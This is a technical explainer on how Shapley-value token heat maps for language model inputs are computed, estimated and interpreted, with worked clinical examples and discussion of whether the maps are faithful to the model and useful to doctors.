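# Shapley-value heat maps for language model inputs: how they are computed, whether they are faithful, and what they do for clinicians

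## What is a Shapley value, and what does a token heat map show?

A Shapley value is one part's share of a result that several parts produced together. Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 in cooperative game theory, the study of how people who work together might divide what they earn. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes it as a central solution concept of that field. In machine learning, the result is a model's output, and the parts are pieces of its input, such as the measurements in a patient's record, the regions of an image, or the words of a text. For texts, software usually displays the shares as a token heat map, which shades each word red if it raised the output and blue if it lowered it.

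Several groups had already applied Shapley's formula to predictive models before Lundberg and Lee (2017) brought six existing explanation methods under one definition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They named their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and the name now covers both a family of methods and a widely available software package. The approach is still used on current models. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies it to language models that read financial text, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about images, dividing the credit for an answer among the words of the question and the pieces of the image.

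When a model reads a clinical note and returns only a risk score, the doctor has nothing to check. A coloured copy of the note may help, but that depends first on what the colours mean, which takes a little arithmetic to explain.

### Tokens, coalitions and the value function

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens, because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two and the question mark counts separately. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5) a probability of coming next. In this example, "No" was the most probable next token, at roughly 36%. A model that writes free text is therefore, at each step, a classifier with a very large number of classes, and we can ask how much each of the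 eight input tokens contributed to the 36%. The same question applies to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative.

An attribution is a number that measures how much one token contributes to the model's output. Computing Shapley attributions requires running the model on incomplete versions of the text. The subset of tokens kept in each version is called a coalition. The value function $v$ turns the model's output on a coalition into a single number, so $v(S)$ is the score when only the tokens in $S$ are present.

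The baseline is the input with every token removed, and its score is $v(\varnothing)$. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use an empty string as the baseline in *llmSHAP*. They point out that a language model still responds to an empty string, so the baseline's score need not be zero. Other baselines and other ways of removing a word give different attributions.

The units do not have to be tokens. Naudot and colleagues gave a model lists of symptoms, asked for the most likely disease, and treated each symptom as one unit, however many tokens it contained.

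### The formula and its axioms

For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ tokens, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in score when token $i$ joins coalition $S$. The sum runs over every coalition without $i$, and the fraction is the weight on each change.

If the tokens enter an empty text one at a time, in random order, the fraction used as the weight is the probability that the tokens already there when $i$ arrives are exactly those in $S$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described the value as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

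A token is equally likely to arrive at any position in the ordering, so each coalition size gets the same total weight, $1/n$. In a note of 100 tokens, half of the weight falls on coalitions with more than half of the note missing. A token's Shapley value therefore depends largely on how the model handles artificial fragments of the note.

Why accept such an average? The usual argument rests on a set of properties, or axioms, that a fair division ought to have. Applied to tokens they are:

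- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the full text's score minus the baseline's score, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- Symmetry: two tokens that change the score equally, whichever coalition they join, get equal attributions.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each token's attribution is the sum of its attributions under those two.

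Shapley proved that only the division in the formula satisfies all four conditions. His own list has three, according to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because his version of efficiency also covers null players. Additivity, the least intuitive of the four, matters when a system averages the outputs of two models, since the attributions then average too. Naudot and colleagues set it aside because they never combine value functions in this way.

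Lundberg and Lee derived the same formula from a slightly different list of properties. Their "local accuracy" is the same as efficiency. They also require consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution must not fall. Their uniqueness proof implies that any method of the same additive type that departs from Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

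This result is strong, but its proof takes the rule for removing features as given. The axioms determine how to divide a score, but not which score to divide or how to represent a text with some of its words removed. Two teams could therefore compute exact Shapley values for the same note and the same model and get different answers without either making a mistake.

### A worked example: "no chest pain"

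Take a model that reads a triage note and returns the probability of a cardiac cause. The whole note is "no chest pain". The scores here are fictional, chosen to keep the sums short. Three words make eight coalitions:

| Words present | Probability of a cardiac cause |
|---|---|
| none (baseline) | 0.10 |
| no | 0.10 |
| chest | 0.20 |
| pain | 0.30 |
| no, chest | 0.20 |
| no, pain | 0.20 |
| chest, pain | 0.80 |
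| no, chest, pain | 0.15 |

Nothing is wrong with this model. It returns 0.80 for "chest pain" and 0.15 for "no chest pain", so it copes with the negation.

Three words can be added in six orders. Each row of the next table shows one order and how much the score changed as each word was added.

| Order of arrival | no | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| no, chest, pain | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| no, pain, chest | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.10 |
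| chest, no, pain | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| chest, pain, no | −0.65 | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| pain, no, chest | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| pain, chest, no | −0.65 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.233 | +0.117 | +0.167 |

In the fourth row, for example, adding "chest" to an empty text raises the score from 0.10 to 0.20. Adding "pain" next raises it to 0.80, and adding "no" last lowers it to 0.15.

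Every row adds up to 0.05, the difference between the full note's score of 0.15 and the baseline's 0.10, because the scores in between cancel. The averages therefore also add up to 0.05, which is the efficiency property.

The formula gives the same answer without listing orders. With three tokens, the weight is 1/3 for joining an empty text, 1/6 for joining each single word, and 1/3 for joining the other two. For "no":

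$$\phi_{\text{no}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.10-0.10) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20-0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.15-0.80) = -0.233$$

Adding "no" to an empty text or to "chest" alone doesn't change the score, but "no" is not a null player, because it does change the score when added to "pain" or "chest pain". The Shapley value of "pain" is 0.05 higher than that of "chest" only because "pain" scores 0.30 on its own and "chest" scores 0.20. When paired with "no" alone, the two words give the same score.

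*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the documentation of the Python package shapiq, applies the same calculation to a real model, a classifier that scores the sentence "I really loved this amazing film". A mask token replaces each absent word, and the full sentence scores 0.472 higher than the fully masked one. The Shapley values add up to that difference: "amazing" gets +0.156, "loved" +0.147, "really" +0.137, "I" +0.043, "film" +0.008 and "this" −0.019. Six words require only 64 scores, but twenty would require more than a million, so software has to estimate the values for texts of ordinary length.

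### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out scores a word with much less computation than Shapley values require. It deletes the word from the full text and measures how much the output changes, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. This takes one extra run of the model per word.

For "no chest pain", leave-one-out gives −0.65 for "no" (0.15 minus 0.80) and −0.05 each for "chest" and "pain" (0.15 minus 0.20). The total is −0.75, although the note scores 0.05 above the baseline. Naudot and colleagues use a smaller case to prove that leave-one-out breaks efficiency. Two features together raise the output from 0 to 1, but neither changes it alone. Removing either one returns the output to 0, so each gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1. The Shapley value gives each feature a half.

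Leave-one-out can underrate repeated information. If a note contains both "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", deleting either phrase may not change the model's output, because the other remains. Both phrases then score zero, even if the output depends heavily on having at least one of them. Shapley values split the credit between them, because each phrase is added before the other in half of the orders.

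Still, leave-one-out is useful in the chest-pain case because each of its numbers describes an edit that a person could make to the real note and check. Deleting either "chest" or "pain" *raises* the model's probability from 0.15 to 0.20, even though both words have positive Shapley values. These results are consistent because leave-one-out measures a word's effect only when it is added last, while the Shapley value averages its effect over all orders. Most of the Shapley value for "chest" comes from one row of the table, where it is added after "pain" but before "no". A reader who takes a positive Shapley value to mean that the score would be lower without the word is therefore wrong about this note.

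### From numbers to colours

In SHAP's *text plot*, red text raises the output when it is present and blue text lowers it. The strength of the colour depends on the size of the attribution relative to the largest one. The shapiq source code has a simple version of this rule, in which a word gets a red box if its value is zero or more and a blue box otherwise. The box's opacity is the word's absolute value divided by the largest absolute value in the text. Under that rule, "no" gets a solid blue box, "pain" a red box at 71% opacity and "chest" a red box at 50%.

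Dividing by the largest value removes the scale, so a single map would look exactly the same if all three attributions were a hundred times smaller. To compare several texts, a shapiq user can set a common maximum for them. SHAP has a similar setting, and its plot uses one scale for texts it displays together.

The colours also leave out the baseline's value and the final score. SHAP shows both in a force plot, a separate strip above the text. Red segments mark text that raises the output from the baseline's value, and blue segments mark text that lowers it. SHAP's developers describe this strip as much more quantitative than the colouring. Anyone who copies only the coloured text into a report or patient record loses the force plot.

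SHAP's plot often shades whole phrases instead of tokens, because the explainer saves time by treating a stretch of text as one unit. If it had treated "no chest pain" this way, the phrase would have a single attribution of +0.05, which might well be the better summary for a doctor.

Some maps show a reader something useful at a glance. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* includes a film-site review in which the reviewer complains of "cheap cardboard sets" and "stilted dialogues". The classifier still gives the review a 92% chance of being positive, up from a baseline of 44%. More than half of that rise, +0.268, is attributed to one occurrence of the word "good", in a passage where the reviewer mentions other people who think *Babylon 5* is good science fiction. The map shows that word in the deepest red, which gives a reader reason to distrust the 92%.

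When people read a heat map, the shading of a word is not the only thing that affects how important they think it is. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that superficial factors such as word length influenced people's importance ratings, even though the colour showed the importance directly. They were able to reduce the distortion by adjusting the shading, and they also explored bar charts as a replacement. In a later user study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that the shading of adjacent words also changes a word's importance rating, and they question whether such maps should work at the level of single words. Both effects could influence how people read the chest-pain note, where the word with the largest attribution has two letters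 and a red neighbour.

### What a reader may wrongly infer

The model's probability for this note is 0.15, only five percentage points above what it returns for a blank note. "Chest" and "pain" are red largely because the model gives 0.80 to "chest pain" without the "no", which would describe a different patient. A doctor who sees only the three coloured words, with red on the two that name a classic cardiac symptom, would naturally conclude that the model found evidence for a cardiac cause and weighed it against the "no".

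Printing 0.10 and 0.15 beside the map would correct the impression that the model rates heart disease as likely, but it would not explain why two words in a reassuring note are red. They are red because of an interaction, which means that the words' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Three separate numbers cannot show this.

None of this is a calculation error, and the doctor may find the map entirely convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what the model did. An explanation can have one without the other, and they warn that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case when somebody has to act on it. Most doctors would find red on "chest pain" reasonable whatever the model had computed, so the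 map's plausibility is no evidence of what the model did.

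## What counts as removing a word, and which output is scored?

The axioms don't specify what a model receives in place of the missing words or which number to take from its output. The invented table for "no chest pain" required neither choice, but with a real model, someone has to make both before a token has a Shapley value.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, used this to object to the usual appeal to the axioms. They listed the ways earlier work had built a value function from a model, showed that the resulting attributions differ a great deal, and concluded that the uniqueness result is "meaningless" as a reason to prefer any one of them. They also found a mistake in Lundberg and Lee's version of the proof, which treats symmetry as redundant. If features are added in one fixed order and each is credited with its effect, the result meets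 Lundberg and Lee's conditions but isn't the Shapley value.

### Deleting, masking and substituting

Deletion takes the word out, so "patient denies chest pain" without "denies" becomes "patient chest pain". Masking replaces the word with a fixed placeholder, such as a mask token, a padding token or a vector of zeros. A variant leaves the text unchanged but blocks the model's attention to the token, so the model cannot use it when processing the other tokens. Substitution replaces the word with another real word, drawn either from other texts or from a language model that predicts what would fit.

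All of these methods can produce out-of-distribution text, meaning text unlike anything in the training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) raises this problem for both deletion and fixed stand-ins. Deletion breaks the grammar, and a mask token may never have appeared in training. A word drawn at random from another note rarely fits the words around it. A language model chooses words that fit better, but when it has to rebuild most of a note from three remaining words, the result may be fluent but unlike a real note.

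The model still returns a number for such text, but *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) uses a small example to show why relying on that number is a problem. In the example, BERT, an older model often used for classifying text, is trained to label single words from a sentiment dictionary, and each label is explained by replacing the word with a mask token. Every attribution then depends on the model's score for a lone mask token, which it never saw during training. That score comes largely from the random starting weights and the training settings, so two copies of the model could agree on every word in the dictionary and still produce different attributions.

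Hase and colleagues also compared five removal methods. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on film reviews and on a sentence-comparison task, removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and blocked attention. On film reviews, BERT lost up to 10.45 percentage points more with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Using substitutes from a language model regularly reduced accuracy by over 10 points more than the best method did, though some of that loss may come from substitutes that changed the meaning of the text.

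One remedy is to train the model on texts with words missing as well as on whole texts. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points, lowered it on whole texts by 0.7 points, and nearly eliminated the differences between removal methods. It only helps people who can retrain the model.

The good result for mask tokens probably doesn't carry over to chat models. BERT's original training consists of filling in masked words, while a chat model learns to predict the next token. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model. They had fine-tuned one to classify film reviews, and the other was the standard version trained to follow instructions. They replaced 10% to 50% of the tokens in 200 reviews and counted an altered review as out of distribution if the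 model found it less probable than 99% of the originals. These are the shares when KernelSHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values, picked the tokens to replace:

| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-following Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| "Unknown word" token | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Blocked attention | 0.0% | 74.1% |
| Words written by another language model | 0.7–0.9% | 1.7–6.4% |

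The figure for deletion depends heavily on which words go. It was only 19.9% when a method based on gradients picked them. The near-zero figures for the fine-tuned model are less reassuring than they look, because fine-tuning makes a model worse at telling ordinary text from odd text. Its output on a half-masked review could still be arbitrary. (The same problem affects tests that judge a heat map by deleting its top words.)

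By contrast, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses a mask token and describes it as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. The Gemma figures make that hard to accept as a general rule, and such a claim needs checking for each model.

Substituted words read better but bring meanings of their own. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) uses the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier labels negative. To measure what "plot" adds to "is fun but", Lu uses a language model to fill the empty places. With "brief" as the last word, the probability of a negative label is 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". This makes "plot" seem to push strongly towards a positive label, but the comparison only shows that "practice" pushes the other way. In Lu's tests, both random and well-fitting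 substitutes often caused "plot" and "but" to be ranked wrongly.

The judgement that a ranking is "wrong" is uncertain here, because Lu's correct ranking also depends on a removal method. Lu asked language researchers for candidate rankings and tested them by replacing words with padding. No source of substitutes was best on all five datasets, but random substitutes did better on three, including both sets of reviews. Lu's proposal, which gives less weight to substitutes that point clearly to one label, improved both kinds.

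The chest-pain note shows how much one substitution can matter. Deleting "no" left "chest pain", with a score of 0.80. Suppose instead that a language model fills the gap, and that half of its suggestions are negations such as "denies", which score 0.15, while the other half are words such as "severe", which score 0.85. The average is 0.50. If the other seven scores stay as they were, the Shapley values become:

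| Word | "chest pain" scores 0.80 | "chest pain" scores 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| no | −0.233 | −0.133 |
| chest | +0.117 | +0.067 |
| pain | +0.167 | +0.117 |

Both columns add up to 0.05. The model and the note are the same, but "no" loses more than 40% of its attribution because the substitutes often restore the negation.

Sometimes it is best to choose the substitute deliberately. Mindful Modeler describes a tutorial that replaces a town's name with the names of other towns. The sentences stay plausible, and the attribution measures the effect of naming this town rather than another, not the effect of naming a town at all.

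### Conditional or interventional?

Behind the choice of substitutes lies an older dispute, mostly about tables of measurements. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $X$ for a random input from the data and $\bar S$ for the removed features. The conditional and interventional value functions are

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

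The conditional version replaces the removed values with ones that tend to occur alongside those that remain. If the blood pressure of an 80-year-old patient is removed, it draws a replacement from other 80-year-olds, while the interventional version draws one from all patients.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference between the interventional and conditional versions with two yes/no features that always agree in the data, each equal to 1 in half of the cases. The model returns the first feature and does not use the second. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the Shapley values divide that 0.5 between the features. The interventional version gives all of it to the first feature. In the conditional version, knowing that the second feature is 1 implies that the first is 1 too, so it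 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Each feature therefore gets 0.25, even though the model does not use the second.

Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake about causes. A program's inputs cause its output, so one input's effect is found by setting that input and leaving the others distributed as usual. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, which is easier to compute. If Janzing and colleagues are right, the interventional version should have been the definition.

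The effect also occurs in models trained on real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features from 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the features, yet conditional values gave credit to the other seven. An auditor checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude from such values that the model uses it. Conditional values are also unreliable when data are sparse. If the patient's value on every feature is unique in the dataset, each feature alone identifies the patient, and all the features get equal credit whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer "baseline Shapley", in which missing features take their values from one chosen reference input, and they prove a uniqueness result for it. A heat map made with mask tokens is an example of baseline Shapley.

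The argument for conditional values is that computing interventional values means running the model on impossible inputs. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built artificial data with 20 features in which, for 1% of cases, the first five features broke a pattern that held everywhere else. A model detected these outliers perfectly, so a good explanation should rank those five features highest. Interventional values failed to do so in a quarter of cases with little noise and two thirds with the most noise, while conditional values made far fewer errors. The scores showed that mixing features from different cases also broke the pattern, so the removal method was itself creating outliers.

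Interventional values can also mislead auditors. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to suppress its direct use of sex. The adjusted network made the same prediction as the original in 98.5% of cases, presumably because it used other features as proxies for sex. Its interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar. An auditor using interventional values would therefore pass a model whose predictions had barely changed.

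Both audit examples are convincing, but one concerns whether the model reads the feature, and the other concerns whether its predictions follow the information that the feature carries. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) draws the same distinction with two experiments. When loan applicants changed the features that mattered most according to interventional values, their predicted risk of default fell much further than when they followed conditional values. In the other experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditional values identified more of those genes than interventional values did. Chen and colleagues recommend being true to the model for most explanations of models.

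Researchers haven't agreed on whether to use conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls them standard, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial.

The dispute is sharper for text because neighbouring words predict each other so well. Given "shortness of", a language model will almost always fill in "breath". Conditional removal of "breath" therefore changes almost nothing, and "of" can receive credit for helping to predict the words around it. Interventional removal avoids this but might produce "shortness of Tuesday". For a doctor who wants to know which words the model used, a mask, a deletion or an interventional substitute works better, provided somebody has checked how the model behaves on broken text. Conditional attributions come closer to showing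 which findings in the note predict the outcome, and a doctor could easily mistake one kind of map for the other.

### Probability or log-odds

For a classifier, the obvious score is the probability of a class. On this scale, a rise from 0.50 to 0.519 equals a rise from 0.98 to 0.999, though the odds grow by 8% in the first case and about twentyfold in the second. Once a few words have raised the probability to 0.98, further strong evidence can barely increase it. Log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, correct for this but exaggerate changes that may not matter in practice. A rise in risk from 0.01% to 0.1% is larger in log-odds than a rise from 20% to 60%.

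For "no chest pain", again using deletion, the log-odds values are −1.13 for "no", +0.66 for "chest" and +0.93 for "pain". The order is the same, but "pain" now gets 82% of the full shade instead of 71%, and "chest" 59% instead of 50%. The values add up to 0.46, which few doctors could convert into a five-point difference in probability. With more than two classes, neither score shows which classes gained the lost probability. On a pneumonia map, a word that moves the model from pneumonia to heart failure looks the same as one that moves it to a harmless cold.

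### Scoring a written answer

When the model writes free text, there is no single class to score. One solution is to hold the original answer fixed and ask how probable the model finds it after each removal. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes this method in Captum, an open-source attribution library. For an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the score is

$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

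Each term in the sum depends on the answer so far as well as the input. If the answer is "The most likely diagnosis is pulmonary embolism", then "embolism" is nearly certain once "pulmonary" is there, whatever remains of the note. One or two terms contain most of the information about the diagnosis, and the rest reflect phrasing. Removing a symptom could therefore lower the score because the model is now more likely to write "PE" than "pulmonary embolism", even though its diagnosis hasn't changed. The score also doesn't show what the model would write instead.

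A user can avoid some of this by scoring each output token separately. Mindful Modeler gives the example of an eight-token input and a six-token answer, which need 48 attributions. These form a table and can't all be shown on one coloured copy of the text.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, combine the log-probability of a fixed answer with a form of conditional removal. They compare the answer's probability given the whole prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. To calculate the second probability, they average over every token in the vocabulary, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the words on either side. This requires no mask token or outside source of substitutes. Because the method removes one token from an otherwise complete prompt, it is related to leave-one-out, and its scores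 aren't Shapley values.

All of these methods need the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude return none, and Gemini returns only those of the most likely tokens. The alternative is to have the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar it is to the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls any rule that turns an answer into a number a "scalarizer" and includes several that measure similarity. One represents both answers as vectors, called embeddings, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Naudot and colleagues' llmSHAP and the earlier TokenSHAP use the same measure.

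Similarity is a risky score for medical text. An embedding may place "Pulmonary embolism is likely, so order a CT scan" closer to "Pulmonary embolism is unlikely, so order a CT scan" than to a differently worded answer that agrees on the diagnosis. A symptom whose removal reverses the diagnosis could then get a lower score than one whose removal only changes the style. With similarity scoring, red also marks words that keep the answer close to the original, whatever that answer was, rather than words that raise the predicted risk of a disease.

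A different scalarizer in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* uses a second model to estimate whether one answer follows logically from the other. This should catch a reversed diagnosis more often, but the second model's errors then affect the heat map.

### Random answers and llmSHAP

Scoring newly generated answers creates another problem, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may respond differently to the same prompt. The log-probability of a fixed answer avoids this problem because nothing is sampled. Naudot and colleagues examine what happens to the Shapley axioms when the value function is random.

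Efficiency depends on the intermediate scores cancelling out. In the order "chest", "pain", "no", the score for "chest" alone appears twice, as the end of the first step and the start of the second. Suppose the model writes its estimate as text and gives 0.20 the first time and 0.26 the second. The three changes are then +0.10, +0.54 and −0.65, which add up to −0.01, but the difference between the full note and the baseline is 0.05. Averaging several answers for each coalition reduces the discrepancy but may not eliminate it.

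Naudot and colleagues prove that symmetry and the null-player property still hold, but only for effects seen in the sampled answers. When the model generates a new answer each time, even an irrelevant symptom will often appear to change the output by chance, so the null-player guarantee may seldom apply.

Their solution is to query the model once for each coalition, cache the result and reuse it wherever that coalition comes up. The value function is then a fixed table, so all the proofs hold again. Caching also saves money, because for $n$ features it needs only $2^n$ answers, compared with $n \cdot 2^n$ for the redrawing version.

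Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is in use. Caching also makes the total always match, whereas a mismatch under redrawing is at least a sign of noise. A map based on one unusual answer therefore looks as tidy as any other. Repeating the whole calculation with an empty cache would show how much the colours change, which a single map cannot show.

To reduce the number of answers further, llmSHAP offers a sliding window. It computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time while keeping everything outside the window, then moves along by one feature and repeats. Finally, it averages each feature's results across the windows. A window of one feature is leave-one-out, and a window as wide as the input gives the full Shapley value.

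Naudot and colleagues use a game with four features to prove that the window breaks efficiency and symmetry. The coalitions $\{a,b\}$ and $\{b,c\}$ score 1, all four features together score 2, and everything else scores 0. Their printed calculation, with a window of two, leaves out the features outside the window, which their own algorithm always keeps. For the window $\{a,b\}$, the algorithm starts from $\{c,d\}$, which scores 0. Adding either $a$ or $b$ leaves the score at 0, and adding both brings it to 2, so each gets 1. The same happens for $\{b,c\}$. The window $\{c,d\}$ starts from $\{a,b\}$, which scores 1, and gives 0.5 each. The corrected averages are:

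| Feature | Printed | Corrected | Full Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| d | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Total | 1.25 | 3.25 | 2.00 |

The conclusion still holds, because the total is wrong and $a$ and $c$ get different values although they play identical roles in the game. But the window assigns too much credit, which is the opposite of the printed error. This happens for the same reason that leave-one-out assigns too much in the two-feature example.

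Naudot and colleagues also tried the methods on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.2, which allows little randomness. The prompts were their symptom lists, each with 4 to 10 symptoms. They measured how closely the other attributions matched the redrawn Shapley values, which they took as the standard. The cached values matched closely at every prompt length, while the agreement for leave-one-out fluctuated and a window of three fell in between.

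Naudot and colleagues offer this modest test as an illustration of their theory. It covers one model, and the standard it uses is random and violates the efficiency axiom. It also measures agreement between attribution methods that all used the same similarity score, so if that score doesn't reflect a reversed diagnosis, none of the methods will either.

By these formulas, ten symptoms require 10,240 answers with redrawing, 1,024 with caching, about 64 with a window of three and 11 with leave-one-out. A short clinical note of 30 sentences, with each sentence as one feature, would need more than a billion answers even with caching.

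## How are the values estimated when a text has hundreds of tokens?

A clinical note of 400 tokens, less than a page, has $2^{400}$ coalitions, which is too many to evaluate, so its heat map always shows estimates. Some methods estimate the Shapley value with random error that shrinks as they make more model calls, while others converge to a value other than the Shapley value.

### Permutation sampling

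Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of the orders in which the tokens can arrive, instead of over all of them:

1. Shuffle the tokens.
2. Start from the baseline and restore the tokens in the shuffled order, each to its own place in the text, running the model after every addition.
3. Credit each token with the change in score when it arrived.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average each token's credits.

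Evaluating one token ordering for a 400-token note takes about 400 model calls, so 100 orderings take about 40,000. At ten calls a second, that is more than an hour for one note.

The attributions have the right total even after a single shuffle, but the individual values can still be wrong. Suppose a sample for "no chest pain" contains only the orders "no, pain, chest" and "pain, no, chest". The averages are −0.05 for "no", −0.05 for "chest" and +0.15 for "pain". They add up to 0.05, as they should, but "chest" is blue when it should be red, and the value for "no" is almost 80% closer to zero than its true value.

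The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders sampled. For "no", the change in score has a standard deviation of about 0.30 across the six possible orders, so 100 random orders would give a standard error of about 0.03, and halving that would take 400. An error of 0.03 hardly matters for a word with a value of −0.233, but many words in a long note have values smaller than 0.03 in magnitude, and their ranking and even their colours may be due to sampling noise.

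### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It scores a sample of coalitions and then looks for one number per token such that adding up the numbers of the tokens present comes as close as possible to the model's scores:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[v(S) - \phi_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

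The weight $\pi(S)$ is the "kernel" in the name. It is infinite for the empty and the full text. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a 2026 taxonomy of such methods, explains that software handles this by fixing $\phi_0$ at the baseline's score and requiring the attributions to add up to the difference between the full text's score and the baseline's. Lundberg and Lee proved that if the sum covers every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

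With three words, the six remaining coalitions all have a weight of 1/3. Under this weighting, the best additive fit for "no chest pain" is the Shapley values, −0.233, +0.117 and +0.167. But no additive summary fits this example well. For "chest pain" without the "no", the Shapley values predict 0.10 + 0.117 + 0.167, or about 0.38, while the model returns 0.80.

In practice, KernelSHAP draws coalitions at random in proportion to their weights, which favours very small and very large ones. For a 400-token note, about 15% of the draws keep or drop just one token, and about 45% keep or drop at most ten. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* explains that a single token's effect is most visible in these coalitions. KernelSHAP also uses every score to estimate all the tokens at once, and it can send its coalitions to the model in large batches. Still, a regression with 400 unknowns needs about 400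 different coalitions to have a unique solution, and far more to make the noise small.

### Grouping neighbouring tokens

The partition explainer in SHAP's software avoids treating every token separately from the start. It arranges the text as a tree, with the whole text at the top, neighbouring stretches below it and single tokens at the bottom. Then it works downwards:

1. Score the empty text and the full text.
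2. Split the text into its two branches and score each branch alone.
3. Give each branch the average of two changes, one when it joins the empty text and one when it joins the other branch.
4. Split each branch in the same way, once with the other branch absent and once with it present, and continue down to the tokens.

The results are Owen values, which are Shapley values for players who belong to groups. An Owen value averages a player's contribution only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* distinguishes a single level of groups from nested groups, whose values it calls "recursive Owen values" or "Winter values".

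If "chest pain" forms a group in the triage note, then "no" can arrive before the phrase or after it, but not in the middle. This rules out two of the six orders. In the other four, "no" changes the score by 0, 0, −0.65 and −0.65, which averages −0.325. The table also shows what happens if the tree joins "no" and "chest" instead:

| Word | Shapley value | "chest pain" grouped | "no chest" grouped |
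|---|---|---|---|
| no | −0.233 | −0.325 | −0.1875 |
| chest | +0.117 | +0.1625 | +0.1625 |
| pain | +0.167 | +0.2125 | +0.075 |

The values in every column add up to 0.05 and contain no estimation error. But the choice of group changes the value of "no" by more than 40% and determines whether "chest" or "pain" gets the deeper red.

SHAP's documentation presents grouping as an advantage for correlated features, because the group receives the credit it would have had as a single feature. This is reasonable for "chest pain", which is one symptom. It also means that the model is never run on text where "no" applies to only half of the symptom. But these benefits depend on a tree that follows the meaning of the text, and a group such as "no chest" has no clinical meaning.

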